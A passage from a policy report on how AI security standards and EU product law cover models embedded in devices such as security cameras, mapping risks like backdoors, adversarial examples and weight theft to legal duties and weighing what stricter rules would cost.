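### Standards written for models

More specific requirements come from standards bodies and security agencies. Under the ETSI baseline for AI security, developers should consider data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference when they analyse threats. They must also publish hashes of model components they supply to others, and check that a model's outputs don't let users work out confidential details of the model or its training data. A camera maker could use these provisions to decide what to demand from the supplier of its pretrained weights. The provisions are less helpful for protecting the finished camera from its owner, because the output checks don't cover power use or emissions.

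For industrial equipment, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology means the systems that control physical processes, such as pumps and power lines. Under these principles, operators should understand the AI they use, consider whether a process needs it, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. They should also ask suppliers about AI built into their equipment, because an operator cannot plan a fallback for a model it doesn't know about.

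Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. They describe what a maker should consider more often than what result it should reach. Two makers could therefore follow the same provision and sell cameras with very different resistance to attack.

### Which technical risks the rules cover

The EU rules are most specific about the risks that embedded models share with other software:

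| Risk | What EU law requires |
|---|---|
| Known flaws in drivers, engines and libraries | No known exploitable flaws at sale, then free fixes during the support period |
| Unknown components | A software bill of materials |
| An attacker replaces the model file | Protection against changes the user has not authorized |
| A backdoor in a pretrained model | Care in choosing third-party components; specific measures only for high-risk AI |
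| Adversarial examples | Specific measures only for high-risk AI, where appropriate |
| Copying the weights | General protection of confidential data |
| Side channels and fault injection | Nothing specific; the maker decides from the risk assessment |

Even the specific requirements have gaps. The list of components needs to include only "top-level dependencies", the parts that the maker's software uses directly. A list that names a chip company's development kit but not its contents would meet this minimum without revealing FatFs. The law also leaves unclear whether a model file counts as a component, so makers who want to trace a flawed public model need the more detailed lists that the G7 group recommends.

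The Cyber Resilience Act bans the sale of products with known exploitable flaws, and it counts a flaw as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively in practical conditions. A flaw that takes 20 million side-channel measurements to exploit may not qualify. Qualcomm's boot flaw might, since an attacker needs only a cable and a few minutes. No update can repair the affected chips, so a maker who wants to put one in a new camera would have to show that such an attack is not a practical risk for that camera, or choose another chip.

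The requirement to protect the model file serves users more than makers. It covers changes "not authorised by the user", so it does not require protection against an owner who deliberately installs a different model. An owner who copies the weights harms the maker, who can decide how much to spend on preventing that.

### What stricter duties would cost

Makers' strongest complaint is that the duties arrived before the standards that explain how to meet them. EU lawmakers partly accepted this, acknowledging in the Digital Omnibus that the delays made compliance more burdensome than expected and risked raising costs significantly. Overlapping laws add to the work, and the new reporting website accepts reports only through a web form, not directly from a company's own systems.

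Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. Suppose testing a camera's security costs €100,000. That adds €1 to the cost of each camera if the maker sells 100,000 of them, but €100 if it sells 1,000. A version with a different chip may need many of the tests again. The law makes some allowances for small companies, which, for instance, can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products because many have poor security and irregular updates, and because users lack the information to choose better ones. Both reasons are stronger for machine learning models, which supports stricter duties for their makers. A buyer can look up how long a security camera will receive patches, but has no practical way to find out whether a pattern printed on a shirt would stop the camera from detecting the wearer. The maker also loses little from such a failure, because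 the camera's owner bears the loss from a burglary.

These arguments support stricter rules for some risks more than others. Makers already have a commercial reason to prevent the theft of their models, and the protections can slow the models down considerably. Protecting just the first two layers of one image classifier against side-channel attacks made it take three times as long to run. Requiring such protection in every camera would mostly benefit the makers, while their customers would get slower products.

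Misleading inputs are a better candidate for regulation. A tester can try a set of printed patterns on a finished camera without access to its model's weights, using only a few dozen attempts per pattern. No known defence would let every camera pass for every pattern, so a strict pass mark might keep useful products off the market. Requiring companies to run the tests and publish the results would cost less and let buyers compare products.
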